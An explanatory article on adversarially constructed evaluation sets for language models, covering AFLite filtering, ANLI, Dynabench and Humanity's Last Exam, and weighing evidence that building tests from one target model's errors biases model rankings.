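# Are adversarially constructed evaluation sets fair for comparing different models?

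## How test sets are built against a model, and what a fair ranking requires

An adversarially constructed evaluation set is a collection of test questions chosen with the help of an AI model, called the target model. The builders keep the questions that the target model gets wrong and drop most or all of those it gets right. Researchers in natural language processing widely adopted the idea from about 2018, and several prominent benchmarks (sets of questions with a scoring rule, used to compare models) from 2025 and 2026 rely on it. Such sets are hard, as their builders intend, but researchers dispute whether they compare models fairly. A test made up of one model's mistakes may count against that model, and against others that resemble it, for reasons that have little to do with how good they are. This criticism comes chiefly from Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking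 in Natural Language Understanding?*, and from Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, presented an online platform for collecting such questions and argued that its users can limit the problem.

### Why builders turned to models

Ordinary benchmarks were becoming too easy. Kiela and colleagues recount that GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks from 2018, saturated within a year, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to distinguish them. When the organisers of its successor, SuperGLUE, asked researchers to submit harder tasks in 2019, they had to reject most of the submissions because BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, already matched or beat the majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. By 2021,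 according to Bowman and Dahl, models had effectively saturated the eight tasks on which BERT had left room for progress.

Many benchmarks still fail to separate the top models clearly. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index equals 1 when the top five tie and drops to about 0.02 when two standard errors separate first from fifth. The count of 29 depends on how they estimate the error. When they changed one setting so that the estimate used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, although their ranking by saturation hardly changed.

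The second reason for building test sets against a model was that models were passing tests by using shortcuts. *SWAG* (2018) is a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the sentence that follows a video caption. People scored 88% on it, and BERT soon scored more than 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) showed that BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the four endings and not the caption, where guessing gives 25%. The wording of the endings was giving the answers away. Nobody can list all such giveaways in advance, but a model that exploits them can be used to detect them, because any question it answers easily is suspect.

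### Filtering a pool of questions

Adversarial filtering takes an existing pool of questions and removes those that the target model answers easily. The term comes from SWAG, which filtered wrong answers rather than whole questions. A language model generated far more wrong endings than the test needed, and a committee of classifiers learned to tell them from the real ones. The builders replaced the endings that the committee caught easily, and repeated this until its accuracy stopped falling. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used the same procedure with a better text generator and with BERT-Large as the classifier.

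*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper variant, AFLite, which removes whole questions and does not retrain the large model at every step. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, set out how it works:

1. Train the target model on a small part of the data, then discard that part.
2. Use the trained model to turn every remaining question into a list of numbers, its features.
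3. Split the questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on the features of one portion and let it predict the answers to the rest.
4. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that came out right.
5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, provided they lie above a threshold, and start again from step 3. Stop when too few questions pass the threshold or the set reaches its minimum size.

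One test of this filter used SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or leaves open another. With RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, as the target, the filter kept about a third of the data, and model accuracy fell from 92% to 62%, where guessing scores about 33%. The simple classifiers determine which questions are removed, and the target model supplies only the features they use, so the surviving questions closely approximate the target's errors but don't match them exactly.

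### Writing questions against a live model

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new questions while they see whether the target model answers correctly, and the builders keep those that it gets wrong. Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, draw the line between the two methods at this feedback. A filter works offline on whatever the pool contains, whereas a writer who sees the model's answers can probe for a weakness and then press on it. (Bowman and Dahl use "adversarial filtering" for both.)

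The standard example is Adversarial NLI (ANLI), which Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected in three rounds. Round 1 targeted BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and a second NLI dataset. Each crowdworker received a Wikipedia passage of 250 to 600 characters (the context) and a target label of entailment, contradiction or neutral. The worker then had to write a sentence (the hypothesis) that truly stood in that relation to the context but that BERT would label differently. For example, one passage reported the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the target label was "entailment". The worker wrote that another individual had "laid waste" to him, and BERT labeled it "neutral".

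After each attempt, the worker saw the probability that BERT gave to each label. If BERT was right, the worker tried again, up to 5 times in round 1 and up to 10 in later rounds. Once BERT was wrong, the worker explained why it might have failed, and two other people independently judged the pair's label. A third person settled any disagreement, and Nie and colleagues threw out pairs that remained in dispute. In round 1, BERT disagreed with the writer on 29.7% of examples, but the examples where it disagreed and verifiers confirmed the writer's label made up only 18.3% of the total. This second figure is called the validated model error rate, the share of all attempts that fool the model and that other people confirm as valid. Verification therefore kept more than a third of BERT's apparent errors out of the test.

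Examples that BERT got right went into the training data. The round 1 test set consists only of verified errors, with 1,000 pairs balanced across the three labels. BERT therefore scores 0.0% on it, "by design" as Nie and colleagues put it, while guessing would score 33%. The same model scores 91.3% on SNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, the target was a group of RoBERTa models with different random starting points, and one was picked at random for each turn, so a score of exactly zero was no longer guaranteed.

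When answers are free text, the builders also have to decide what counts as a mistake. Bartolo and colleagues had people write questions about a passage and mark the answer in it. A model's answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the human answer exceeded 40%, which lets "New York City" pass for "New York". Writers got wrong answers from BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model, 59.4% of the time, and from RoBERTa 44.0% of the time.

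### From one target to a panel

More recent test builders often use a target panel of several models and keep a question only if all or most of them get it wrong. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), subject experts submitted questions that were first screened against several leading models. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and human reviewers cut these to 2,500. Models still score slightly above zero on the finished test. Phan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since a model may guess differently when given the same question again.

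Some panels are much stricter than others. *KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in sequence on about 68,000 Korean exam questions and removed any question that any of them answered correctly. The final benchmark has 3,466 questions. *ARCH-B* (2026) used a looser rule, sending a question to manual review if at most two of four models answered it correctly. That left 1,013 of 2,200 candidates, including 610 that only two of the four models had answered incorrectly. It also warns that a question every model misses may be difficult, but may also be ambiguous or invalid.

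### What makes a ranking fair

A fair ranking orders models on a test by their relative ability at the task the test is meant to measure. This definition follows Bowman and Dahl's first criterion for any benchmark, which is that a clearly higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. They distinguish the task, which is a skill, from the benchmark, which is one concrete attempt to measure it, and they concede that nobody can prove in general that a benchmark matches its task.

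Low scores alone do not make a ranking unfair, because a test that takes forty points off every model leaves their order unchanged. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different fault. The paper reran several benchmarks and compared the results for three models with those from HELM, an established public evaluation. It treats differences in scores as expected, but where the order of the three models changed, it concludes that the benchmark was measuring whether a model kept to the required answer format rather than its ability.

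On a set built against a target model, the "something other" is the overlap between a model's errors and the target's. A score on such a set mixes it with two things that belong there, the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the model. Call the target A and any other model M, and suppose that both have answered the whole pool from which the test comes. Then:

**score of M = 1 − (errors that A and M share ÷ all errors of A)**

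M's score is 1 minus the share of A's errors that M also makes. M's errors on questions that A got right have no effect, because those questions are no longer in the test. This is the basis of Bowman and Dahl's complaint, since a model can reach the top by making fewer errors than A or merely by making different ones.

Take a pool of 100 questions. A gets 80 right, and its 20 errors become the test.

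| Model | Right out of 100 | Errors | Errors shared with A | Score on the 20-question test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0% |
| C | 90 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| D | 70 | 30 | 6 | 70% |

C is the best of the three models and D is the worst, yet D ranks first because the test includes every item C gets wrong but only 6 of the 30 that D gets wrong.

The order of C and D flips only when C's errors follow A's closely and D's do not. If the models' errors were independent, C, which misses 10% of the pool, would miss about 10% of A's errors and score 90%, while D would score 70%, as in the table. If all questions instead lay on a single scale of difficulty and every model failed the hardest ones first, C would miss the ten hardest and score 50%, as in the table, while D would miss everything A missed and score zero. C ranks ahead of D in both cases. Errors that follow A's closely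 might be found within its model family, meaning models that share a pretrained base, an architecture or a developer, and so may make similar mistakes. The target penalty is the loss of score or rank, for the target or its family, beyond what the difficulty of the questions explains.

A scores zero under every arrangement, even though D is weaker, so A's score carries no information about its ability. C has some protection, because a model with half as many errors as the target cannot score below 50%, and one with a tenth as many cannot score below 90%. A weak model's score has no comparable upper limit. D could have scored 100% if all 30 of its errors had fallen on questions that A answered correctly.

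The formula assumes a fixed pool, but in real model-in-the-loop collection the writers shape the pool as they go, favouring items the target gets wrong. The example also assumes that the score out of 100 measures true ability, but builders use a target model partly because they distrust that score. If C had earned its 90 through giveaways in the wording, its fall on the filtered set might correct an inflated score. A change of order therefore does not prove unfairness without independent evidence of which model is better.

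Overlap between the questions that two models fail also needs to be compared with chance. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions for AI agents, kept only those that gpt-oss-120b failed. A weaker Llama model then failed 78.8% of the remaining questions. The paper takes this as a sign that the choice of filter sets how difficult the questions are, not which ones are valid. But a weak model fails many questions anyway. If the Llama model failed 79% of the whole pool, about the same overlap would be expected even if its failures were unrelated to those of gpt-oss-120b.

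BERT-Large was used to filter HellaSwag's wrong endings, but it still scored highest of the models that Zellers and colleagues tested, with 47.3% against 41.7% for OpenAI's first GPT. Its score stayed above zero because the filtering stops when accuracy no longer falls, and because human checkers then replaced wrong endings that looked plausible. However, the other models were smaller or older, and a large lead in ability can outweigh the penalty for being the filter. The result therefore doesn't show whether stronger models still come out ahead when the models are closer in strength, or whether their errors follow the pattern of C and D.

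## The case that these sets rank models unfairly

A single test set cannot show how much being the target lowered a model's score, because nobody knows how that model would have scored on a set built against another model. Phang and colleagues addressed this by building each test against 18 models in turn and ranking all 18 on every version. The models date from 2018 to 2021, so their scores are outdated, but few later experiments compare as many targets.

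### Filtering only the test

Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on a whole dataset and then split it into training and test portions, so a fall in score could come from a harder test or from poorer training data. Phang and colleagues changed the algorithm to filter only the evaluation questions, leaving the models' training data intact. AFLite still runs its usual rounds on a working copy of the training questions, with 64 weak classifiers in each round, but these classifiers also predict the answers to the evaluation questions, which they never train on. Each round removes every evaluation question that at least 75% of the predictions got right, with no limit on the number removed. For most targets, the first round removed more than half of the evaluation set.

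Phang and colleagues applied this to the validation sets of four datasets. SNLI and MNLI test natural language inference, while Cosmos QA and SocialIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. They chose datasets whose builders had not already used a model to make them harder. The 18 models came from eight families, including BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, and the largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

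Phang and colleagues tuned one version of each model to build the tests against and another, in a separate run, to evaluate. They tuned the first on only 10% of the training data for the two NLI datasets and on 5,000 examples for the others, and they fully tuned the second. An evaluated model therefore never took a test built against an exact copy of itself, but at most one built against a version with the same pretrained base. They averaged their results over three tuning runs and three filtering runs.

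### Lower scores and unstable ranks

Filtering with a stronger target model made the tests harder for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. After filtering with the strongest target, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, by contrast, most models stayed far above chance even after the harshest filtering.

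The weakest models were an exception, as their scores rose slightly on three of the four datasets when the targets got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, and that filtering with a weak target leaves the questions on which those rules fail. A strong target answers such questions correctly, so the filter removes them.

The models' ranking also depended on the target, even excluding cases where the target and the evaluated model shared a base. The ranking changed most on MNLI and SNLI when the target was strong. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, though their exact order varied.

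Phang and colleagues offer an innocent explanation for part of this. Building a set against a strong model leaves questions that are hard for nearly every model, so the scores bunch together just above chance. On the harshest MNLI and SNLI sets, the models scored between about 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart, so a few lucky answers can change their order.

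The unfiltered ranking is also an unreliable baseline on these two datasets. Six models scored between 89.6% and 90.8% on full MNLI, so their order was already close to random. On Cosmos QA, where the top five ranged from 78.5% to 87.6%, the strong models mostly stayed near the top after filtering. Some of the instability on the NLI sets is probably due to models being too similar for any version of the test to separate well.

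### Whether models lose more to their own filter

The more direct evidence of a target penalty comes from testing models on examples that were filtered using their own base model. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the filtered set. All but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose.

A fall in rank proves little for a model near the top. The best of 18 models can only stay where it is or fall, and if filtering shuffled the ranks at random, it would fall 8.5 places on average. But a random shuffle would also lift models in the lower half, with the 14th rising 4.5 places on average. Since no model rose on any of the four datasets, noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

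A more telling test would compare how far a model's score falls when the set is filtered against that model with how far it falls when the set is filtered against a different model of equal strength. Phang and colleagues plotted the scores for every pairing and report that filtering tends to hurt the target model more than others "on average", but they don't report a matched comparison that would show how much more.

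A table in Le Bras and colleagues' paper allows a small version of this comparison. They filtered SNLI using three target models, BERT, RoBERTa and the older ESIM. The accuracies of BERT and RoBERTa were as follows.

| Target used to filter SNLI | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 points |
| BERT | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 points |
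| RoBERTa | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 points |

RoBERTa's lead is 4 points smaller when RoBERTa is the target than when BERT is, which is consistent with a target penalty. RoBERTa still comes first every time, so a difference of this size matters only when comparing models that are already close. Part of the difference may arise because RoBERTa's filter leaves a harder set, and gaps between models tend to shrink as scores approach chance. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the training data here, so the rows differ in both training and test data.

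Their results on ImageNet, a test of image classification, show no visible penalty for EfficientNet-B7, the model the set was built against. It lost 20.9 points, the least of eight models, and kept first place. Four ResNets, which have a different architecture, lost between 27.3 and 31.5 points. But EfficientNet-B7 was also the best model before filtering, and without a second target there is no way to tell whether it would have led by more on a set built against a ResNet.

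In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered a bank of 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examinations for judges against Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Ovcharov showed Haiku each item's options without the question, eight times in random order, and dropped any item that it answered correctly five or more times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question, below the 25% expected from guessing.

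The filtering did not put Haiku at an unusual disadvantage when the question was visible. On a sample of the bank, Haiku scored 80.5% on dropped items and 57.5% on kept ones, a difference of 23 points. Three models that had no part in the filtering, from Meta, Google and Mistral, showed differences of 25 to 28 points. Haiku placed fourth of 13 models on the dropped items and fifth on the kept ones, half a point behind the model in fourth place. However, this filter targeted guessing from the options. A filter that removed every question Haiku answered correctly when shown the full question would lower its score much more.

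On the options-only version, models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89 across twelve models, but it dropped to 0.58 when Ovcharov excluded a model that chose option A on 92% of items. With eleven models, 0.58 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Questions on which people disagree

SNLI and MNLI include labels from five people for each validation question, and the builders kept a question only if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues used these labels to check what kind of question survives adversarial filtering. Average agreement was 88.5% on full MNLI but 73.2% on the questions left after filtering with the strongest target model, and it fell similarly on SNLI. The MNLI questions removed in the first round had 90% to 91% agreement, whichever model was the target.

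Agreement on a single question cannot be lower than 60%, or three people out of five. An average of 73.2% therefore means that for at least a third of the surviving MNLI questions, only three of the five people chose the official answer. Le Bras and colleagues found the same tendency in SNLI. Human accuracy, which they estimated using the dataset's annotators, fell from 88.1% on the full set to 77.8% on the set filtered with RoBERTa.

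Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. This matters for fairness because ambiguity can produce a target penalty by itself. Suppose that 100 questions each have two equally defensible answers, and the key lists one of them. The target will disagree with the key on about 50, and a builder who keeps only the target's errors will keep those 50. The target scores zero on them, while an equally able model that chooses between the answers independently will match the key on about 25. AFLite uses weak classifiers, so its effect would be less extreme, but in the same direction.

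Questions with low agreement can still be useful. Phang and colleagues object to counting a single majority label as the right answer to such questions. They suggest collecting more human labels and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of opinion. They also note that filtering with several targets would not stop contested questions from being over-selected, since filtering with each target they tried favoured them.

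### Sets that people wrote against a model

Besides filtered sets, Phang and colleagues tested models on ANLI, whose examples crowdworkers wrote to fool a model they could query as they worked. Each tested model was trained on SNLI and MNLI. On round 1, about half the models scored at chance and the stronger ones scored well above it. On rounds 2 and 3, nearly all scored at chance except the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the model the crowdworkers were trying to fool in those rounds, scored markedly below chance.

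A score well below chance is harder to attribute to noise than a change of rank, because it requires errors that match the ones the builders collected. The RoBERTa tested was a different version from the one the crowdworkers had attacked, since ANLI's targets had also trained on data from earlier rounds. The shared errors apparently came from the pretrained base or from training data that both versions had in common.

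The reading-comprehension sets that Bartolo and colleagues collected against three targets showed a milder version of the same pattern. Each set was slightly harder for its target than for other models, but stronger models still did relatively better. Phang and colleagues decline to draw firm conclusions from either collection because such questions are expensive to write, few sets exist, and only two of the 18 models they tested had served as targets. They also tested mostly encoders, which read a text and classify it, and no text generators such as GPT-3.

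In a 2022 workshop version, Phang and colleagues added a third method, TextFooler, which attacks a model by substituting words in existing questions. They again found that the tests were harder and that rankings could depend heavily on which model was targeted. They advised researchers to "tread carefully" with all three methods.

### An incentive to be different

Bowman (who also co-wrote the study with Phang) and Dahl had argued that the problem would affect how researchers build models as well as how they rank them. Since a model isn't penalized for errors that differ from the target's, they conclude that researchers have a reason to make models that are "different without being better". For example, a team could avoid all of the target's pretraining data so that its model would be less likely to repeat the target's peculiar mistakes. That model might then top the leaderboard and appear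 to be an advance.

They describe this as a possible strategy and give no example of anyone using it. Gaining a few points this way also wouldn't be worthwhile if avoiding good data made the model worse overall. But a team that used different data or a new architecture for other reasons would get the same advantage, and might credit it to the quality of its ideas.

Bowman and Dahl also object that filtering can narrow what the test covers. If the target model has already mastered negation, for instance, most questions about negation will disappear. A new model that handles negation badly will then lose very few points, even though the task requires that skill. They accept that filtering can remove questions with trivial giveaways, but argue that it also removes questions the target answered through real skill, because the procedure doesn't distinguish the two.

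Filtering against one model may leave clues in the answer options that other models can use. Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the target, Haiku, answered 51.5% of the supposedly clean items correctly without the question. A high score on that set could therefore still come partly from these clues, even though Haiku's low score made the set look free of them.

### "Unfixably broken"

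Bowman took the argument further in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a July 2022 talk at the workshop where the shorter version of the Phang paper appeared. Bowman called the method "unfixably broken" for making benchmark test sets, whereas the Phang paper says its findings do not rule such sets out.

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that adversarially constructed sets could make people look incompetent too. Anyone who makes some errors will score zero on a test made only of those errors. Even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes disagree with the majority on a matter of judgment, and the answer key will count this as an error. A builder could collect such cases into a language test on which that person scores 0%. Having other people verify the answers would not prevent this, because they would confirm the majority's view.

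The argument shows that a low score on such a set is weak evidence about a model's absolute ability. It is less conclusive about whether the set can rank models, which Bowman treats in the same paper as a largely separate issue. The person in the example would rank unfairly low, as would anyone with very similar judgment, but everyone else might still be ranked correctly. In an abstract in the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Bowman makes the narrower claim that these sets can shift rankings against systems resembling the current state of the art. Builders usually target a strong current model, so the models at risk of ranking too low include the leading ones and those closely related to them.

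In the talk, Bowman still describes adversarial methods as promising for training data, for studying how models fail and for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. In such a comparison, testers can attack every model, so the errors don't all have to come from one. Bowman and Dahl had proposed competitions of this kind, alongside regular testing on an ordinary benchmark, to measure how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong. The results would not cover a later model unless testers attacked it too.

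To build a lasting benchmark, Bowman would first decide which features of language and which subject areas to test. Careful workers would then write a representative sample of questions, and others would check them thoroughly. Attacks on models could still help with planning by revealing features worth testing. Writers could also aim for questions that stump people who lack the necessary preparation, as the builders of the reading test QuALITY did, so that no model's answers determine which questions stay.

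Writing questions carefully is slow, but Bowman argues that the test sets can be small because pretrained models no longer need a large training set for each test. The size needed depends on how hard the questions are. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand questions can detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, while detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They estimate that a set of 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. A small set therefore works only if careful writers can produce questions that strong models still get wrong, and most of the tasks that researchers submitted to SuperGLUE in 2019 did not meet this condition.

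## The case that the bias can be managed

Defenders of adversarial collection point out that the ordinary benchmarks it was meant to replace can also rank models unfairly. When every leading model scores near the maximum, chance decides much of their order. Kiela and colleagues concede that several objections to Dynabench are valid, but offer it as a partial solution to this problem.

### Worst cases and moving targets

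An ordinary benchmark estimates a model's average accuracy. Kiela and colleagues find the worst case much more interesting, because a system in a critical role has to handle whatever input people give it. Someone trying to make a model fail will come closer to its worst case than a random sample of questions would.

This is a good reason to attack a model, but a weaker reason to use the results to rank other models. A set of one model's failures samples that model's worst-case behavior. For a second model, it is only a set of hard questions and may miss that model's own worst failures.

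The other main argument is that a benchmark can change its target models over time. Dynabench collects data in rounds, each targeting one or more of the best current models. Researchers use the verified errors both to test models and to train stronger ones, which can become the next targets. A model that is at a disadvantage as the target of one round therefore need not be the target of the next.

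In each of the four rounds of the platform's hate speech project, trained analysts tried to write posts that the model would misclassify, and the researchers then retrained the model with those posts. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. The posts became harder with each round, but the model's error rate still fell. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so it had learned more than the habits of the analysts who attacked it.

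The rounds also produce a score that needs no fixed test set, the validated model error rate. In 2021 it was 33.2% for NLI, 33.7% for reading comprehension, 35.0% for sentiment and 43.9% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues took these rates as evidence that none of the four tasks was solved. They warned against comparing the rates across tasks because the writing interfaces and target models differed.

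### Replies to the charge of bias

Kiela and colleagues say a target model could distort the results if writers concentrate on one of its weaknesses, and newer models then fix that weakness but lose abilities gained in earlier rounds. They propose scoring every model on all rounds and on any good static test, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. They compare this to software testing, where developers keep old tests after writing new ones.

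The questions might also depend too heavily on the target model. To reduce this risk, they recommend targeting many different architectures, with several training runs of each. ANLI's later rounds targeted only RoBERTa models, but Dynabench's fourth NLI round used two architectures. They add in a footnote that ANLI results did not differ dramatically across models, so this dependence was "not necessarily a big problem yet". They don't say how large a difference would count as dramatic, and Phang and colleagues later found that RoBERTa-Large scored below chance on the rounds that had targeted RoBERTa models.

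How much a panel of models helps depends on how the builders combine its members' results. If they keep only questions that every member gets wrong, fewer questions will reflect one model's quirks, which makes comparisons among models outside the panel fairer. But every member will then score zero or close to it, even if the members differ widely in ability, and almost any model outside the panel will rank above them.

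Builders can instead collect equal numbers of errors from two models, A and B, and combine them. Each model scores zero on its own half. If A makes 10 errors in the original pool, B makes 20, and they share 5, then A fails 25% of the items B got wrong, while B fails 50% of the items A got wrong. A, the better model, therefore comes out ahead. On average, the better of the two models always scores higher, as long as they share some errors. A model that wasn't used to build the test still has an advantage over both, because no part of the test consists of its own errors. When the errors come from three or more models, uneven overlaps can also rank those models in the wrong order.

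The bias is harder to manage for future models. Nie and colleagues meant ANLI to challenge even "as yet undiscovered models and architectures", but Kiela and colleagues admit that nobody can account for models that are not yet in the loop. They assume that a varied panel approximates such models if its members are already good at the task. A strong panel avoids many of the mistakes a weak one makes, so its remaining mistakes should lie closer to the truly difficult cases. They say they can't guarantee this.

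### Attacking each model separately

The adversarial competitions that Bowman and Dahl accept avoid much of this problem, because people try to fool every competing model and the one they find hardest to fool wins.

To compare models fairly, the organisers have to keep everything else the same, including the writers. Kiela and colleagues expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers do. Ideally, each writer would attack all the models without knowing which is which, and in random order because writers improve with practice. The instructions should also stay the same, since people in Dynabench's sentiment project wrote more varied sentences when they edited an existing review than when they started from scratch.

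ANLI shows how easily conditions other than the target model change between rounds. Its validated error rate roughly halved after the first round, to below 10%. The target models had become stronger, but the builders also allowed writers more tries and drew the third round's passages from new kinds of text, so the stronger models may not explain the whole fall.

The organisers also need one rule for checking and counting successes. Dynabench's overall rate of 33.2% for NLI is hard to reconcile with ANLI's much lower rates, because ANLI makes up the first three of Dynabench's four NLI rounds and the fourth had only just begun. The difference probably comes from how attempts were counted.

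The time writers spend is another possible measure. In experiments by Bartolo and colleagues, writers took longer to produce each valid question when the target model was stronger. A competition that gave every model the same number of attempts but let writers spend longer on some would hide this difference.

Even in a well-controlled competition, it takes about 6,000 attempts per model to reliably distinguish a model that people fool 20% of the time from one they fool 18% of the time, and more if a few writers make most of the attempts. The writers' success rate can also mislead if they discover one trick and repeat it, because a model with a single obvious weakness may then look worse than one with many obscure weaknesses.

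### Humanity's Last Exam as a test of panels

Humanity's Last Exam screened questions with models from several developers, much as Kiela and colleagues recommend. Phan and colleagues tested every submitted question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A short-answer question passed only if every model tested got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess.

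The table below lists the scores at release in early 2025. Two of the models could not process images, so only the text-only column compares all eight.

| Model | On the filtering panel? | All questions | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 6.6% |
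| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | – | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | No | – | 13.4% |

On text-only questions, the four panel members average 4.8% and the four outsiders 7.9%. A target penalty would produce a gap like this, but so would a difference in ability. Builders usually filter with the strongest models they can get, so an outsider that does better is often a newer model. Three of the four outsiders are also reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, compared with only one of the four panel members in the table (o1).

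Closer comparisons show no consistent penalty. Grok 2, the only outsider that is not a reasoning model, beat GPT-4o but lost to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were both on the panel. Among the reasoning models, o1 beat one outsider and finished 0.7 points behind another, DeepSeek-R1. That gap is about 15 questions, which chance could easily produce. These comparisons don't rule out a penalty of a few points, because nobody knows how the models would have scored on questions filtered by a different panel.

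Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The same caution applies to rankings, because small gaps can reflect only a few questions. GPT-4o scored 0.3 points below Grok 2 on the full set, a difference of about eight questions out of 2,500.

All of these models are now out of date, and mistakes in the test's answer key matter more as scores rise. Phan and colleagues had experts check two samples of 200 questions, revising the set in between, and estimated that experts disagree with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. FutureHouse, a research organisation, argued in July 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Phan and colleagues replied with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions that found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

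Filtering makes wrong answers in the key more common. Suppose 2% of the 70,000 attempted questions had a wrong answer in the key. Almost all of those 1,400 would pass the filter, because a model that answered correctly would appear to have failed. They would then make up 11% of the 13,000 questions that got through. If 15% of the final key were wrong, a model that always answered correctly would score only about 85%. Near that score, a model could gain on other models by giving the same wrong answers as the key.

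Phan and colleagues also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update with corrections and new questions. Like Dynabench's rounds, it would let them replace old target models, though each new set of models would introduce its own bias.

### Checking a finished benchmark for bias

After building a test set, its builders can check for bias by comparing the models used for filtering with related and unrelated models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. They filtered the requests with five models, one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, and kept a request only if at least two of them refused it. Refusing earns a high score, so any bias should help the filtering models, whereas a set built from a target model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage.

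Three models from outside these five families averaged 6.17 on a ten-point scale. The Claude models averaged 8.81 and the GPT models 8.75, but Qwen averaged 6.27, close to the outside models, and Gemini (5.66) and DeepSeek (5.62) scored below them. Liu and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT lead because of better safety training. That is plausible, since a general advantage from filtering should have raised the scores of all five families. However, Gemini and DeepSeek might have scored even lower without the filter.

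The statistical evidence is also inconclusive. A test comparing the 15 models from the filtering families with the three outsiders found no significant difference (p = 0.30). But the estimated 95% range for the families' average advantage was 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the data are compatible with almost no advantage or a large one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that three outsiders are too few and the filtering models share training history with later models from the same developers.

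In a second, better-designed check in the same study, Liu and colleagues tested whether models scored differently on conversations written by another model from their own family. Four models had written the test conversations. The researchers adjusted every score for the model's overall average and the question's difficulty. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that Claude had written, while Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. If a benchmark's builders recorded which target model failed each question, they could use the same calculation to estimate how much each family loses on the questions aimed at it.

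Such a calculation might help explain a result in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Experts wrote 413 business problems, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain, and rewrote them until Claude Haiku 4.5 met at most 60% of the checklist on average. Human experts then graded six stronger models. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first, with acceptable answers to 56.9% of the problems, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 51.3%. But on the 100 problems where Haiku did worst, Fable 5 dropped to second. Haiku is also an Anthropic model, so a family penalty could have caused the drop. With only 100 problems, however, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance is an equally good explanation.

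### Correcting scores for difficulty

If a set is merely harder than the original pool, there is a way to undo the effect. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, sort questions into levels of difficulty and write a model's overall score as a weighted sum:

**overall score = sum over all levels of (share of questions at that level × accuracy at that level)**

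Suppose a model gets 95% of easy questions right, 70% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones. In a pool that is 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, it scores 74.5%. In an adversarial set that is 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard, it scores 48.5%. Anyone who knows the original shares can recover the 74.5% by using them to weight the model's accuracy at each difficulty level in the adversarial set.

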